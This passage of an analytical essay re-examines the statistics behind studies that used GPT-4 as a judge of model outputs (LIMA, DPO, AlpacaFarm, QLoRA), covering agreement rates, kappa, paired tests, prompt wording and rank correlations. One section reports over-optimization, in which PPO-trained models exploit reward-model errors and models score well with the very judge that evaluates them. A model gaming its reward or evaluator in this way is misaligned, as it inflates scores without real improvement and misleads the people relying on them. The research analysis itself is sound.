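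Draws cannot explain the larger margins, because people and GPT-4 declared them about equally often, in 23% and 21% of comparisons on average. This makes LIMA a partial exception to the pattern of GPT-4 declaring fewer draws. The two rates differed widely only when one of the responses was GPT-4's own, where people declared draws on 25% of pairs and GPT-4 on 15%. In that comparison GPT-4 was also harsher on LIMA than people were, but only by 4 points, less than when the opponent was Claude, so the results give no clear sign that GPT-4 favoured its own responses.

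The larger margins matter for one of the paper's main claims, that LIMA outperformed DaVinci003 even though OpenAI had trained the latter with RLHF. With human annotators, LIMA won about 132 comparisons and lost about 105. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in twelve if people had no overall preference, so the human verdicts only suggest that LIMA was better. With GPT-4 as the judge, LIMA won about 162 and lost about 69, which is very unlikely to be chance, so a reader with only GPT-4's verdicts would consider the result secure.

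### Five scores that cannot be ranked

Zhou and colleagues measured tie-discounted agreement on 50 randomly chosen examples. This measure gives half a point when exactly one of two annotators declares a draw. The table also shows each score as points out of 50, assuming one pair of verdicts per example, and gives the widest 95% interval the score could have.

| Annotators compared | Agreement | Points out of 50 | Widest 95% interval |
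|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd–crowd | 82% | 41 | 71–93% |
| Crowd–author | 81% | 40.5 | 70–92% |
| Author–GPT-4 | 79% | 39.5 | 68–90% |
| Author–author | 78% | 39 | 67–89% |
| Crowd–GPT-4 | 78% | 39 | 67–89% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by only two points out of 50, or 4 percentage points, while each score has a margin of error of up to about 11 percentage points. The true margins are somewhat smaller because some examples score half a point. For a score of 80%, the margin would be about 7 percentage points if no two annotators picked opposite winners, and about 9 if half-point disagreements were as common as in MT-Bench.

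The usual formula also becomes unreliable in samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data. With 100 yes-or-no questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and is more accurate for small samples. For 40 successes out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89%, and the usual one from 69% to 91%. The two differ by about two percentage points at each end, which is small compared with the width of either interval.

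These intervals treat each score separately, but all five scores come from the same examples. A hard example could lower several scores at once, so comparing them example by example might be more precise. Even that comparison could not establish which pairings agree more. The strongest possible evidence for the largest gap would be four examples on which one pairing scored half a point more than the other, with equal scores on the remaining 46. If the two pairings were really equally good, all four differences would still favor the same pairing one time in eight.

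### Whether GPT-4 is on a par with people

LIMA finds no clear difference between how well crowd workers agree with each other and how well they agree with GPT-4, but this does not show that the two are equal. The agreement scores were 82% between crowd workers and 78% between crowd workers and GPT-4. If we treat the scores as independent and assume the same share of half points as in MT-Bench, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 16 points in the crowd workers' favour to 8 points in GPT-4's. Matching the scores by example would probably narrow the interval, but that requires the individual verdicts.

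The tie-discounted score also makes agreement look high. Two annotators who chose independently at the crowd's overall rates would score about 53%. Correcting for this chance agreement gives weighted kappas of roughly 0.53 to 0.62 for the five scores, assuming the shared examples had the same mix of verdicts as the whole study.

Parity is still plausible, because in the MT-Bench votes GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That result is based on hundreds of comparisons, so it is much better evidence than LIMA's.

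Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) have since proposed a formal test for claims of this kind in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 shared examples. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model is allowed to do slightly worse than the person, because its verdicts are cheaper. It passes if it meets this standard, by a statistically significant margin, against at least half of the annotators.

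Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version of the test for studies in which different people annotate different examples, and found that about 100 examples are often enough. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each, so parity is common but can't be assumed.

LIMA's 50 examples are at the bottom of the range Calderon and colleagues recommend. Calculating both crowd–crowd and author–author agreement presumably required at least two verdicts from each group on every example. The researchers may therefore have had enough data for a formal test, but the paper reports only the five averages.

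Zhou and colleagues also wrote that GPT-4 "almost always agrees with itself", even though its output is partly random. This shows that its verdicts are repeatable, but they could still be biased, since a judge that always picked the first response would also agree with itself every time.

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* concluded that GPT-4 had essentially passed the "Turking Test" for this task. Efrat and Levy, who also co-wrote the LIMA paper, introduced that test in *The Turking Test* (2020) to see whether a model can follow written instructions, including those given to workers on Mechanical Turk. In the original test, people checked whether each output was valid, for example whether the model had written suitable questions about a news story, and they agreed on 98% of a sample. A choice between two chat responses can't be checked for validity in this way. GPT-4 could follow the instructions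 perfectly and still prefer different responses than people do, so the comparison with the Turking Test adds nothing to the agreement scores.

### The authors' several roles

The authors split into two groups to write prompts. Group A wrote 200 of the 1,000 training examples, including the answers, and another 50 prompts for development. Group B wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the authors picked the other 70 from the Reddit forum AskReddit. The authors gave their training answers a uniform tone, and many of these answers begin by acknowledging the question. They used the development prompts to choose by hand which saved version of the model to test.

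The researchers who trained LIMA graded 50 of its responses themselves, rating 25 as excellent, 19 as a pass and 6 as a failure. They were also annotators in the agreement check.

Separate groups should have kept the test prompts independent of the training data, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote "significant contact between the groups before the annotation process" and say the resulting shared assumptions are visible in the data. The test prompts therefore probably resembled LIMA's training examples more than a stranger's questions would, which may have given LIMA an advantage. Of the 50 prompts whose responses the authors graded, 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format. The authors added 13 unrelated prompts to the other seven, and LIMA failed on 20% of these 20 unrelated prompts, compared with 12% of the original 50. With so few unrelated prompts, that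 difference could easily be chance.

An advantage of this kind would raise LIMA's win rate with any annotator. If the prompts suit LIMA, its responses may really be better, and both people and GPT-4 will prefer them. High agreement between people and GPT-4 therefore does not show whether the choice of prompts was fair.

The authors may have favoured LIMA when annotating, because they knew the style of the training answers and might have recognised its responses even without names. Their preferences could not have affected the win rates directly, since those came from crowd workers and GPT-4. The crowd–author score of 81% does not necessarily rule out a bias towards LIMA, even though it is almost the same as the crowd–crowd score.

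Agreement scores cannot show whether the authors favoured LIMA more than the crowd did, because they ignore the direction of a disagreement. Suppose each verdict is worth 1 if it favours LIMA, 0.5 if it is a draw, and 0 if it favours the opponent. Tie-discounted agreement is then 1 minus the average difference between two annotators' values, so 81% agreement means an average difference of 0.19. The authors' average value would be 0.19 higher than the crowd's if they were more favourable to LIMA in every disagreement, but the two averages would be equal if the disagreements cancelled out.

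The extreme case is unlikely because crowd workers differed from each other by 18 points on average, so most of the 19 is probably ordinary disagreement. A bias of several points could still have gone unnoticed. The author–author score is also only weak evidence against such a bias. Authors who shared a preference for LIMA's style should agree with each other more than with outsiders. They agreed slightly less, but the difference is only one and a half points out of 50.

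The researchers screened crowd workers with trial tasks and kept those with the highest agreement scores, which further complicates the comparison. The screening probably raised the crowd–crowd score, and if it measured agreement with the authors, it raised the crowd–author score as well.

A more direct check would compare how often the authors and the crowd workers preferred LIMA on the 50 shared examples. With so few examples, the result would be uncertain by about 10 points either way.

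## Direct preference optimization: 25 student volunteers and two judge prompts

Annotators in the next study almost never declared a draw, so draws hardly matter there. The wording of GPT-4's prompt mattered more, since GPT-4 preferred the researchers' new training method to its main rival in 54% of comparisons with one prompt but only 47% with a shorter one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the training method known as DPO. The usual form of RLHF first trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, without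 letting the model drift too far from its starting point. DPO is much simpler to run, so the researchers mainly had to show that its results were as good as PPO's. They used GPT-4 to judge summaries and dialogue, and ran a human study to justify using it.

### Three methods against one baseline

The volunteers compared summaries of posts from the forum Reddit. The baseline in every comparison was a PPO model at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and at 0 the model always picks the likeliest one. The researchers compared three sources of summaries with this baseline:

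- DPO, at temperature 0.25.
- SFT (supervised fine-tuning), a model trained on human-written summaries but not on preferences, also at temperature 0.25.
- PPO-1, which is the baseline model itself at temperature 1, where its summaries are much worse.

They chose a strong, a middling and a weak competitor to cover a range of quality.

The 25 volunteers were Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science, and each judged 25 comparisons. One finished too late for the analysis, which left 600 judgments. The totals imply that each volunteer worked on only one of the three match-ups: 11 people judged DPO, eight judged PPO-1 and five judged SFT. Each PPO-1 comparison was judged by two people, as were 125 of the 150 DPO comparisons. Only one person judged each SFT comparison, so the study has no measure of human–human agreement for SFT.

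The survey asked volunteers to answer "I can't tell" only when two summaries were nearly identical, while GPT-4 had to pick a winner. Volunteers answered "I can't tell" seven times, and the researchers dropped those judgments. Counting them all as disagreements would lower each agreement rate by at most about two points. GPT-4 saw the summaries in random order, so position bias could make its verdicts less consistent but would not systematically favour one method.

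The table gives the published results. Each win rate is the share of comparisons in which the method beat the baseline, without draws.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, simple prompt and people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
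| Agreement, concise prompt and people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | – | 87% |

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and called it "a reasonable proxy for human evaluations". In the DPO column, the 65% agreement rate between people has a standard error of about four points, so the differences of two to five points between that rate and GPT-4's agreement with people could easily be chance.

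### How the prompt changed the winner

Both prompts asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added that a summary should leave out unimportant details, and that a good one is "both precise and concise". The researchers tried this version because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given the simple prompt.

The extra wording raised DPO's win rate from 47% to 54%, a net change of about ten comparisons out of 150. This turned DPO's loss to PPO into a win, but each rate has a standard error of about four points, so neither is clearly different from 50%. People preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time, with a standard error of slightly more than three points, so DPO's lead is probably real. GPT-4 therefore chose the right winner with the concise prompt, and the claim that DPO is at least as good as PPO at summarizing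 does not depend on the choice of prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt because its win rates were closer to the human ones, then used the same human judgments as evidence that GPT-4 was reliable. A judge usually looks better on the data used to tune it than on separate data. With only two prompts to choose from, the advantage is probably small, but the paper reports no test of the chosen prompt on separate human judgments.

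The choice of prompt also depended on whether the researchers wanted to match human win rates or individual human judgments. The concise prompt came closer to the human win rate for DPO (4 points away instead of 11) and SFT (11 instead of 16), but was one point further away for PPO-1. GPT-4 agreed with individual judgments more often under the simple prompt for DPO and PPO-1. Across all 593 judgments, it agreed with about 77% using the simple prompt and about 76% using the concise one. If the researchers had selected the prompt by raw agreement, they could have chosen the simple one, and would then have reported that DPO lost to PPO.

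The prompts differed mainly in the direction of GPT-4's disagreements with people, which raw agreement doesn't measure. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 82 of the DPO judgments, favouring PPO in 56 and DPO in 26. With the concise prompt, which is the longer of the two, it disagreed on about 89, favouring PPO in 50 and DPO in 39. Disagreements were no less frequent with the concise prompt, but more of them cancelled out.

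The volunteers answered a question worded almost the same as the simple prompt, but GPT-4 came closer to their win rates when it was given the prompt that also mentioned concision. The added wording corrects for GPT-4's preference for length in these summaries, but it may not suit others. For example, if a model wrote very short summaries that left out important points, a prompt that rewards concision could make GPT-4 too lenient.

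Later papers differed in which prompt they used. *β-DPO* (2024), which describes a variant of the method, judged summaries with the simple prompt, while *Self-supervised Preference Optimization* (2024) used the concise one. Both reported GPT-4 win rates, but the numbers are not directly comparable, because changing the prompt alone moved DPO's win rate by seven points in the original study.

### Other evidence on prompt wording

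Several studies have since measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on its prompt. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) tested different prompts on the two kinds of data used in the DPO paper, forum summaries and dialogue. They found that the prompt had a significant effect and described the agreement between their judges and people as "mediocre". They define a judge as a specific model with a specific prompt, so by their definition the DPO study tested two judges, and its results for one may not apply to the other.

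Even prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models ten questions, with two equivalent prompts and 20 trials for each. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Some of these changes may be random, because the same models also gave different verdicts when the prompt stayed the same. In the main experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict.

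Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the two effects in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges the same instruction twice and a reworded instruction twice, then subtracted the disagreement that occurred without rewording. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, which included choosing between MT-Bench responses. By the researchers' own threshold, the effect was large enough to matter in practice on two tasks. It was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The *JudgeSense* prompts differed only in wording, whereas the DPO study's concise prompt added a criterion, so it was more likely to change the verdicts.

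The prompt in the DPO study changed the direction of the errors more than their number, and the same pattern appears in a very different task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten recent models to mark 600 exam answers as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and more detailed prompts barely changed this. But those prompts reduced the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points. Switching to another model changed that share by up to 56.1 points. These judges made few errors, whereas GPT-4 disagreed with people on a third of the DPO judgments, so a change in the direction of its errors could alter the win rate much more.

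### Agreement after correcting for chance

GPT-4 agreed with people most often on PPO-1, the weakest method. With the concise prompt, agreement was 85% for PPO-1 and 67% for DPO. However, people preferred the baseline summary to PPO-1's in 83% of judgments, so a judge that always chose the baseline would have agreed with them only two points less often than GPT-4 did.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement. The paper does not report it, but we can estimate it from the published win rates and agreement. For PPO-1 with the concise prompt, the agreement expected by chance is 0.17 × 0.12 + 0.83 × 0.88, or 75%, which gives a kappa of 0.40. The table gives the same calculation for every pairing.

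| | DPO | SFT | PPO-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt and people | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Concise prompt and people | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Between people | 0.28 | – | 0.54 |

These approximations assume that the win rates and agreement rates cover the same judgments, and that the people who judged a comparison second had the same overall preferences as those who judged it first. Rounding in the published percentages could also change each kappa by up to about 0.04.

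The correction removes most of the difference between the easy and the hard match-up. Agreement on PPO-1 was 18 points higher than on DPO, but kappa was only 0.07 higher. Agreement on PPO-1 was higher mostly because nearly everyone preferred the baseline, not because GPT-4 was much better at recognising people's individual preferences.

Kappa also changes how agreement between GPT-4 and people compares with agreement between people. For PPO-1, raw agreement is almost the same, at 85% between GPT-4 and people and 87% between people, but the kappas are 0.40 and 0.54. The gap comes from the rare cases in which PPO-1 won. When one volunteer preferred PPO-1, a second volunteer agreed about 62% of the time, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed about 41% of the time. For DPO, kappa is higher between GPT-4 and people (0.33) than between people (0.28).

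Neither difference is conclusive. The PPO-1 gap of 0.14 has a standard error of roughly 0.16, because only about 100 comparisons had two human verdicts and few of those favoured PPO-1. The results are consistent with GPT-4 agreeing with a person as well as a second person does, but also with it doing noticeably worse when the weaker system wrote the better summary. The low kappa between people on DPO also means the volunteers often disagreed about the paper's most important comparison.

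### A paired test for the win rates

For SFT, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with people on 79% of judgments and had its highest kappa, yet it gave SFT a win rate of 32%, while people gave it 43%. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) also found that some of the 13 judges it studied had high percentage agreement with people but gave very different scores.

The SFT gap could still be chance. If 43% and 32% came from two separate samples of 122, they would differ by only 1.8 standard errors. But people and GPT-4 judged the same summaries, so a paired test would be more sensitive.

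The usual choice is the McNemar test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores every comparison on which people and the judge agree, since these add equally to both win rates. Let b be the number of comparisons in which people preferred the method and the judge preferred the baseline, and c the number in which the reverse happened. If the two win rates are really equal, b and c should differ only by chance, like heads and tails. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the test statistic as

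z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

A z beyond about 2 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

Papers rarely report b and c, but when there are no draws, we can calculate them from the published percentages. b + c is the share of disagreements times the number of judgments, and b − c is the difference in win rates times the same number. For SFT, the only whole numbers that fit the rounded percentages are b = 20 and c = 6, so z = 14/√26, or about 2.75. Using the rounded percentages directly in the formula gives 2.65.

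| Method and prompt | People chose the method, GPT-4 the baseline | GPT-4 chose the method, people the baseline | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, simple | 56 | 26 | 3.3 |
| DPO, concise | 50 | 39 | 1.2 |
| SFT, simple | 24 | 4 | 3.8 |
| SFT, concise | 20 | 6 | 2.7 |
| PPO-1, simple | 18 | 10 | 1.5 |
| PPO-1, concise | 20 | 10 | 1.8 |

The counts for DPO and PPO-1 could be off by one or two because of rounding. The assumption about matching judgments applies here too.

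GPT-4 with the concise prompt therefore judged SFT more harshly than the volunteers did, by more than chance would explain. The high agreement strengthens this conclusion. If people and GPT-4 had agreed on only 60% of the comparisons, the same 11-point gap would give a z of about 1.9, because a gap of that size is more likely to arise by chance when there are more disagreements.

Even with only 26 disagreements, the choice of test version makes no difference here. Fagerland and colleagues compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios. In some of them, the formula above exceeded its intended 5% rate of false alarms, reaching at most 5.4%. The exact version never did, but it was so conservative that it often missed real differences. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the exact one-sided p-value and then doubles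 the difference. For the split of 20 to 6, the formula and the mid-p test both give a p-value of about 0.006, and the exact test gives 0.009.

Dependence between judgments is a more serious concern. In the DPO and PPO-1 match-ups, most of GPT-4's verdicts count twice, once for each volunteer, which makes z too large. At worst, the second volunteer adds no information, and z should be smaller by a factor of about 1.4. The z for DPO with the simple prompt would then be 2.3, which chance would still not easily produce. The SFT comparisons had one volunteer each, but apparently only five volunteers in all. Even if all five had favoured SFT more than GPT-4 did, a test that counted each person as one observation would give a p-value of 0.06. The gap is convincing for these five people but is weaker evidence about people in general.

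It would also have affected what a reader concluded about the methods. The volunteers chose SFT over PPO in 43% of comparisons (95% interval 34% to 52%), so the two may be equally good. GPT-4 chose SFT in 32% (about 24% to 40%), which makes PPO seem clearly better.

In all six rows, GPT-4 judged the PPO baseline more favourably than people did. A remaining preference for longer summaries on GPT-4's part could explain this, if the baseline's summaries were longer than the others. A bias towards PPO would have made the paper's case for DPO look weaker than it was.

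### Results that the volunteers did not check

The volunteers only compared one model's summaries with another's. For the main summarization results, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. DPO's higher win rate is consistent with the volunteers' preference for DPO over PPO, but the study did not test how well GPT-4 judges a model against a human writer. The researchers also applied the concise prompt to news articles, changing only the words "forum post". DPO won 36% of these comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, again without a human check.

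The dialogue results had even less support, because the paper reports no human study of GPT-4's verdicts on dialogue. The researchers used an Anthropic dataset in which each conversation ends with two possible responses and a record of which one a person preferred. GPT-4 judged whether each model's response or the preferred one was more helpful. Based on these verdicts, the paper reports that DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred responses.

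The agreement on summaries is weak evidence that GPT-4 and people would agree on dialogue, where the criterion was helpfulness and the prompt was different. GPT-4's win rates for summaries were closer to people's when the prompt included an instruction about concision, but the dialogue prompt had no such instruction. One of the paper's examples shows why this could matter. When a user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement, DPO produced a long response that ran to the length limit. GPT-4 praised the detail in this response and preferred it to a short reply that asked the user what the essay was about.

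In another example, a user asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The preferred response in the dataset was "11", and GPT-4 wrongly chose it as the direct and accurate answer. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out this error, which counted against DPO. A few selected examples cannot establish whether GPT-4's errors favoured DPO overall.

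Later work suggests that people agree about dialogue at least roughly as often as about summaries. *MA-RLHF* (2024), a study of another training method, measured human–human agreement on 50 samples from each of the same two datasets. It found 72% agreement for dialogue and 64% for summaries, close to the 65% for summaries in the DPO study. With standard errors of six to seven points, the difference between 64% and 72% could be due to chance. The dialogue figure provides a human baseline but does not show whether GPT-4 would agree with people as often.

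*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which tries to stop DPO from producing overly long responses, copied the DPO paper's concise prompt for summaries and its dialogue prompt. The volunteers' judgments provide some support for the concise prompt but none for the dialogue prompt.

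## AlpacaFarm and QLoRA: two studies that compared rankings of systems

The DPO volunteers compared three systems with one baseline, which is too few to test whether people and a model judge would rank a larger field in the same order. Two other studies did test this. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.98, while *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of only 0.55. Most of this difference comes from one small model that people rated well and GPT-4 rated poorly, so the studies disagree less about whether model judges can be trusted than the two correlations suggest.

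Both figures are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the same systems. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of six systems differ only by a swap of the third and fourth systems, Spearman's correlation is 0.94 and Kendall's tau is 0.87. Neither measure depends on whether the swapped systems were almost equal or far apart.

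### How AlpacaFarm collected its verdicts

AlpacaFarm is a set of tools for testing training methods cheaply. Researchers comparing methods for training models on human preferences normally pay people twice, first to supply the preferences and then to evaluate the trained models. AlpacaFarm uses language models for both steps. Dubois and colleagues wanted to show that the methods would rank in the same order whether people or language models did this work.

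Each system answered 805 instructions from five existing collections, and the judge compared its responses with those of DaVinci003. For this judge, the researchers wrote 13 prompts (five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for DaVinci003) and chose among them at random to imitate a group of people with different tastes. They instructed GPT-4 to prefer long responses in one prompt and short ones in another.

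Mechanical Turk workers gave the human verdicts, at a cost of $242 per system. The researchers tested 34 workers on 25 comparisons for which most of the paper's five student authors had chosen the same answer. They kept the 16 workers who agreed with the authors on more than 70% of the test, and later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. As in the LIMA study, this selection probably raised the agreement scores.

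In AlpacaFarm, workers had to pick a winner. They could call a response "slightly better", but the researchers counted this as a full win, so there are no draws and only one way to calculate the win rate. The simulated judge agreed with the majority of three workers on 65% of comparisons, and a fourth worker agreed with that majority on 66%. Chance agreement is about 50% with two options, so these figures give kappas of roughly 0.30 and 0.32. The judge did about as well as the fourth worker, but neither predicted the majority's choice well.

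### Ten systems and two swaps

The table shows the ten systems that have both a simulated and a human win rate against DaVinci003. Each rate has a standard error of 1 to 2 percentage points.

| System | Simulated judge | People | Difference | Models judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | +9.2 | same |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | +8.5 | same |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | −8.3 | trained separately |
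| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | −5.7 | trained separately |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | −3.8 | trained separately |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% | −1.5 | same |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% | −7.6 | same |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | −1.3 | trained separately |
| DaVinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | −8.1 | same |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% | +4.8 | same |

The two SFT models are versions of LLaMA 7B trained on 10,000 and 52,000 example answers. SFT 10k was the starting point for the four methods that learn from preferences. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Expert iteration trains the model on responses selected in a similar way. Binary FeedME continues training on the preferred response from each pair.

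The rankings differ in only two places. People put PPO above ChatGPT and SFT 10k above SFT 52k, while the simulated judge reversed both. The first swap is less surprising given that the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its responses short, and both people and the simulated judge tended to prefer longer ones. The two swaps give a Spearman correlation of 1 − 24/990, or 0.98. Among the six models the researchers trained, only the second swap remains, and the correlation is 0.94.

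If the study had included only the four systems involved in the swaps, the correlation would have been 0.60. Adding systems that both rankings put in the same place raised it to 0.98, although the two disagreements remained. Some of these, such as LLaMA 7B and GPT-4, were very easy to place.

The simulated and human win rates also differed considerably, despite the correlation. GPT-4 came first in both rankings, but its simulated rate was 9.2 points higher than its human rate, a gap of more than four standard errors. The judge may have favoured GPT-4 and ChatGPT because both models were part of it. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators preferred responses from their own model. But the judge also gave larger margins in general, as GPT-4 did in the LIMA study. For five of the six systems where people and the judge evaluated the same model, the simulated rate was further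 from 50% than the human rate.

Later studies have also found that a judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be inaccurate. *FindLink* (2026), which trains a model to assess scientific connections, reports a correlation of 0.958 between human and judge scores for 12 systems. But people gave one of those systems, Hunyuan-7B, 3.48 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2.25.

### Two PPO models under one name

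PPO's two win rates, 46.8% and 55.1%, come from different models. The researchers trained the first on simulated preferences and had the simulated judge evaluate it. They trained the second on human preferences and had people evaluate it. The 8.3-point gap therefore combines the effects of training and judging.

A separate experiment helps tell them apart, because people also judged the best PPO model trained on simulated preferences. In the table, this is assumed to be the model with the 46.8% simulated rate.

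| Model | Simulated judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| SFT 10k, before PPO | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO trained on simulated preferences | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO trained on human preferences | – | 55.1% |

The judge rated the simulated PPO model about 4 points higher than people did. People rated the model trained on human preferences about 12 points higher than the simulated one. These two effects partly offset each other, so the published gap is smaller than the effect of training alone.

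The first two rows are a bigger problem for anyone who uses such a judge as a benchmark. According to the simulated judge, PPO had improved the model by 10 points, but people saw no improvement. Apart from some added random noise, the preferences used for training came from the same 13 prompts that were later used to evaluate the model, so PPO had in effect trained the model to score well with the judge that evaluated it.

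This does not contradict the main claim of Dubois and colleagues, which was about methods. PPO was the best of their training methods in both pipelines, so a researcher who chose a method in simulation and then retrained with human preferences would have chosen well. But it means the 0.98 is not evidence about how a judge ranks finished models. That evidence comes from the seven models that both people and the judge evaluated (the six marked "same" and the simulated PPO model), for which the Spearman correlation is 0.89. Among SFT 10k, SFT 52k and PPO, however, people and the judge agree on the order of only one of the three pairs. The human rates for these three models are within 4 points of each other, so their true order is uncertain.

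### Over-optimization that GPT-4 did not reproduce

A reward model only approximates the preferences it learned from. If a language model is trained too heavily to maximize reward, it starts to exploit the reward model's errors, and its responses get worse even as their reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimization. Dubois and colleagues saw it with human preferences, where the win rates of PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration first rose with more optimization and then fell.

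When the researchers used a single GPT-4 prompt both to supply the preferences and to evaluate the results, the win rates never fell. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have wrongly concluded that much more optimization was safe. Best-of-1024 also looked much better than PPO in this setup, but people preferred PPO.

The researchers attributed this to GPT-4's consistency. They measured how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 26% for the pool of 13 prompts and only 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Consistent preferences are easier for a reward model to learn, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. For training, the researchers also reversed a random quarter of the pool's verdicts, which raised the pool's rate to 43% and reproduced the rise and fall.

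Most of the effect came from the random reversals. Neither the pool without them nor the single GPT-4 prompt showed a decline. The researchers chose the 25% rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimization, so the match with human feedback on this point is partly by design. The experiments are better evidence that noisy preferences cause over-optimization than that the simulated annotators behave like people.

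The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the pool did, so raw agreement would have favoured the judge that misrepresented the effects of training. But its verdicts were better training data. People preferred the responses of a PPO model trained on them in 50% of comparisons, compared with 43% for the model trained on the noisy pool's verdicts.

### QLoRA's tournament

QLoRA is a method for training large models with much less memory by storing most of their weights at low precision. Dettmers and colleagues used it to train Guanaco, a family of chat models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They compared four of these models with GPT-4, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna-13B on 80 prompts. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of responses, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. Judges could declare a draw.

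The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every model started at 1,000 points. Before each comparison, the ratings give a model's expected score against its opponent:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

The model's rating then changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The standard system sets S to one half for a draw. When two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 64%, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses.

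Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so Dettmers and colleagues averaged them over 10,000 random orders. The paper reports 95% intervals of ±1 point for the ratings based on GPT-4's judgments. These intervals appear to cover only the effect of the ordering, since 80 prompts are too few for such precision. A win rate near 50% on 80 comparisons has a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points, or about 39 Elo points. Each rating is more precise than that because it draws on comparisons with several opponents, but not nearly precise enough to justify ±1.

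| System | Elo, people | Rank | Elo, GPT-4 as judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1 | 1348 | 1 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 2 | 1022 | 2 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 3 | 879 | 8 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 4 | 992 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 5 | 974 | 4 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 6 | 913 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 7 | 966 | 5 |
| Bard | 909 | 8 | 902 | 7 |

GPT-4 rated its own responses much more highly than people did. Its expected score against an opponent rated 1,000 is 88% when GPT-4 judges and 73% when people judge. Dettmers and colleagues called this a possible bias, and also found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever response came first.

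On single comparisons, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of the three workers had a kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.42 for agreement among the workers, which was lower when both systems were strong. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, unlike in the MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm results. The true gap may be larger, because a majority is usually easier to match than an individual. The paper's authors also often disagreed with each other when they compared responses from ChatGPT and Guanaco 65B.

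### The effect of Guanaco 7B

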